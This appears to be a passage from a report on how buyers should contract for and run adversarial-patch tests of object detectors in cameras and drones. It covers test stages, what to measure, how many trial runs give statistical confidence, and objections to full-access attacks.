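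**Known patches.** A test with a printed patch still belongs to this stage if the attacker never had the defended detector. *ARMOR* (2026), which presents a training method for overhead detectors, reports such a test. The attacker had the training data and the original model, and stuck a printed patch on a car's roof. The undefended detector's confidence in the car was 0.01, while the ARMOR-trained detector's was 0.75, or 0.59 with motion blur. These results are encouraging, but the attacker didn't optimize the patch against the ARMOR-trained detector, and whether 0.59 counts as a detection depends on the operator's threshold.

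For tests with digital adaptive attacks, the contract should require the vendor to provide the weights, the code for every step of the defense, and an engineer who can answer questions about it. It should also require several kinds of attack and a positive control. An audited certificate can replace these tests only for the patches and objects it covers.

A vendor may object that a digital failure is an artefact of the simulation, and will sometimes be right. Phute and colleagues report that testers often paste the patch onto a coloured placeholder after the simulator has drawn the scene. If the placeholder is located a couple of pixels off, the patch can look quite different from one frame to the next, which no real print would do. Phute and colleagues argue that this overstates the attack's strength. A fair rule is to let the vendor contest a digital failure by paying for a printed test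 of the same pattern.

The team prints the patterns that did the most damage in stage 3 and uses them in a physical adaptive test. If the prints made for the undefended detector don't fool that detector, the trial doesn't count as a pass.

The buyer, not the vendor, should choose the second team, and a bonus for each successful attack gives that team a reason to keep trying. The team should start without the first team's results, so that it doesn't inherit the same assumptions, and receive them about halfway through. The re-examination of 13 defenses by Tramèr and colleagues shows that a second attempt is worth paying for even when the first team was competent.

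**Re-testing.** The contract should list the changes that trigger a new test: new weights, a different threshold or image size, another camera, any change to the defense, and compressing or converting the model for a smaller computer. The US manual requires testers to consider the effects of compression and conversion. The team must optimize its attacks again for each new version. If the vendor retrains the detector on patterns that beat it, those patterns move to the stage 2 library and the team must make new ones. The team must also repeat the printed trial if the digital results get worse or if the camera or defense has changed.

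### What to measure

The main measure should be the share of encounters in which the system, at its operating threshold, misses the object. An encounter is one person or vehicle passing through the camera's view once. An encounter counts as a miss if the system gives no usable detection by a stated deadline, such as the moment the person reaches the fence. AP50 is still worth reporting for comparison with published work.

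The definition of usable depends on the system's job. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on stop signs suggesting that a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule only if its detector fails for many frames in a row. A weapon that loses its target after a short gap in detection may need a much stricter definition.

The tester should count false alarms in ordinary use and false boxes under attack. On Armory's street scenes, the stronger attack raised the undefended detector's miss rate from 16% to 40% and its false boxes from about 4 to 43 per image. That many false boxes could make the display useless even where the real objects still had boxes.

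The defense itself makes the detector miss some objects. To count them, the tester runs the same footage with the defense on and off and lists every object that only the undefended detector finds. The camera-only results on the 20 street test images show why this count is needed.

| System | Objects missed, no attack | Objects missed, weaker patch attack | False boxes per image, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
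| Undefended | 16% | 32% | 4.1 |
| With JPEG compression | 25% | 39% | 3.5 |

The defended detector missed more objects than the undefended one, both with and without the attack. These are net figures, so the defense may have erased more objects than they indicate if it also recovered some that the undefended detector had missed. A vendor could present this as an improvement by reporting only that the attack raised misses by 14 points with the defense and 16 points without it.

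The tester also needs to measure delay per frame under attack, on the computer that the vendor will deliver. AdROD-II, which starts extra detectors only when an object disappears, took just 3% longer than the ordinary detector while the patch was still too far away to have any effect. A speed test on clean footage would therefore miss most of the delay that AdROD-II adds. The tester should report the delay for the slowest 1% of frames as well as the average, because those frames may occur when an attack begins.

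### How many runs are enough

Suppose the contract allows the system to miss at most 5% of encounters. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the chance of no misses in n independent runs would be 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59. So 59 runs without a miss support a miss rate under 5% with 95% confidence.

If the contract tolerates c misses, the tester needs the smallest n for which

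$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\le 0.05$$

where p is the highest miss rate the buyer will accept.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Runs needed, no misses | Runs needed, one miss | Runs needed, two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The contract has to set the number of tolerated misses before the trial. Suppose a vendor has one miss in 59 runs and persuades the buyer to continue to 93. A system with a true miss rate of 5% then gets two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 4.8% to 7.5%.

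The shortest plan is also the most likely to reject a good system. A system that misses only 1% of encounters has a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a miss, a 76% chance of passing the 93-run plan, and an 87% chance of passing the 124-run plan. A vendor confident in its product should prefer a longer trial, and the buyer can offer that choice in the contract because all three plans give the same protection against a bad system.

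These numbers hold only if the runs are independent. Frames from one pass are not independent, because they show the same person wearing the same print in the same light. A 20-second pass at 25 frames per second produces 500 frames but counts as one run.

Runs with the same patch aren't independent either. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs with the same print, and each print gets m runs, then n runs are worth roughly

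$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If ρ, the correlation between runs that use the same print, is 0.3, then 60 runs split evenly across six prints are equivalent to about 16 independent runs. A perfect score would still leave a miss rate of up to 17% plausible. If each print either always works or never does, ρ is 1, the 60 runs are equivalent to only six, and the bound rises to 39%.

An attacker can choose the most effective print, so an average over prints is also the wrong measure. A more useful plan is to screen several prints with about ten runs each, then film 59 new runs with the most damaging one, or with the one that lowered the detector's confidence most if none caused a miss. The screening runs don't count towards the 59 because the team used them to choose the print. With six prints and ten screening runs each, this takes 119 runs. The result applies to the strongest print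 the team found, and more runs can't extend it to patterns that nobody has made.

Spreading runs evenly over many conditions can hide a weakness in one of them. Suppose the team divides 60 runs equally among 30 combinations of distance, angle and light, and the system misses the object half the time in one combination but never in the others. That combination gets only two runs, so there is a one in four chance that the system detects the object in both and the weakness goes unnoticed. The buyer should therefore give the full number of runs to each condition that matters most, such as the gate at night.

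Simulation can help choose those conditions. Phute and colleagues chose 100 of 5,400 possible combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which makes each kind of weather, each camera path and so on appear about equally often. The sample can be used to estimate how much each factor matters by itself, but it is too small to show how factors interact. A team could use a similar sample to find the worst weather and camera path, then simulate those more thoroughly before testing outdoors.

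False alarms should be calculated as a rate over time. If they occur independently at a steady rate, running the system for T hours without one is evidence that the rate is below about 3/T per hour. To show fewer than one false alarm per day, the system must run on 72 hours of ordinary footage without any.

### Objections to adaptive tests

Some people will say that an attacker with full access is unrealistic. RAND argues that the Pentagon needs to consider whether adversarial attacks are operationally feasible and what effects they could have in the real world. DARPA's solicitation likewise criticizes earlier research for often assuming that the attacker has the model's weights and complete control of the input, and it treats the resulting success rates as an upper bound.

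An acceptance test can usefully start with the upper bound, strong attacks with full access to the model. If these fail, the buyer has much less reason to argue about what an enemy might know. If they succeed, it becomes important whether an enemy could feasibly carry them out, and the team can repeat the test with score queries only or with no access. The buyer might then accept the system on condition that the vendor protects the weights and can replace the model quickly after a drone is captured. RAND's point is a good reason not to reject every system that fails the full-access test, but it doesn't justify skipping that test.

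A related argument is that nobody has shown such attacks working in war, but the risks may still be large. DARPA writes in its description of SABER that the attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and gives this as a reason why the risks remain largely unknown.

Filming time is a stronger objection. For a 5% limit, the team films 59 passes in each of four conditions: the adaptive print, the unoptimized control, the print made for the undefended detector, and no print. At five minutes each, these 236 passes take about 20 hours, or three working days, not counting any screening runs. A 1% limit needs 1,196 passes and about 100 hours, and every further round of printing adds to the total.

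A program that buys targeting drones can afford this, but a town with ten cameras probably can't. The town would do better to share one trial with other buyers of the same product. If that isn't possible, it can stop after stage 3, as long as it treats the system as untested against printed patches and doesn't rely on the cameras as its only alarm.

The last objection is that ordinary unfamiliar paint matters more than optimized patterns. This may be true for some military detectors, such as those that must find the striped trucks in Ukraine, but the best controlled evidence suggests the opposite. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* also tested its rendered people on new backgrounds. Average precision was 0.86 to 0.89 for people in random camouflage patterns and 0.38 to 0.51 for people in optimized patterns of the same colours. However, the test was entirely digital and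 didn't include a detector trained on military images.

The printed trial can settle the question for a particular system because it already includes unoptimized controls, and adding a few striped or freshly repainted vehicles costs little. If the system misses more of these vehicles than the contract allows, it fails, even if it does well against the adaptive prints.
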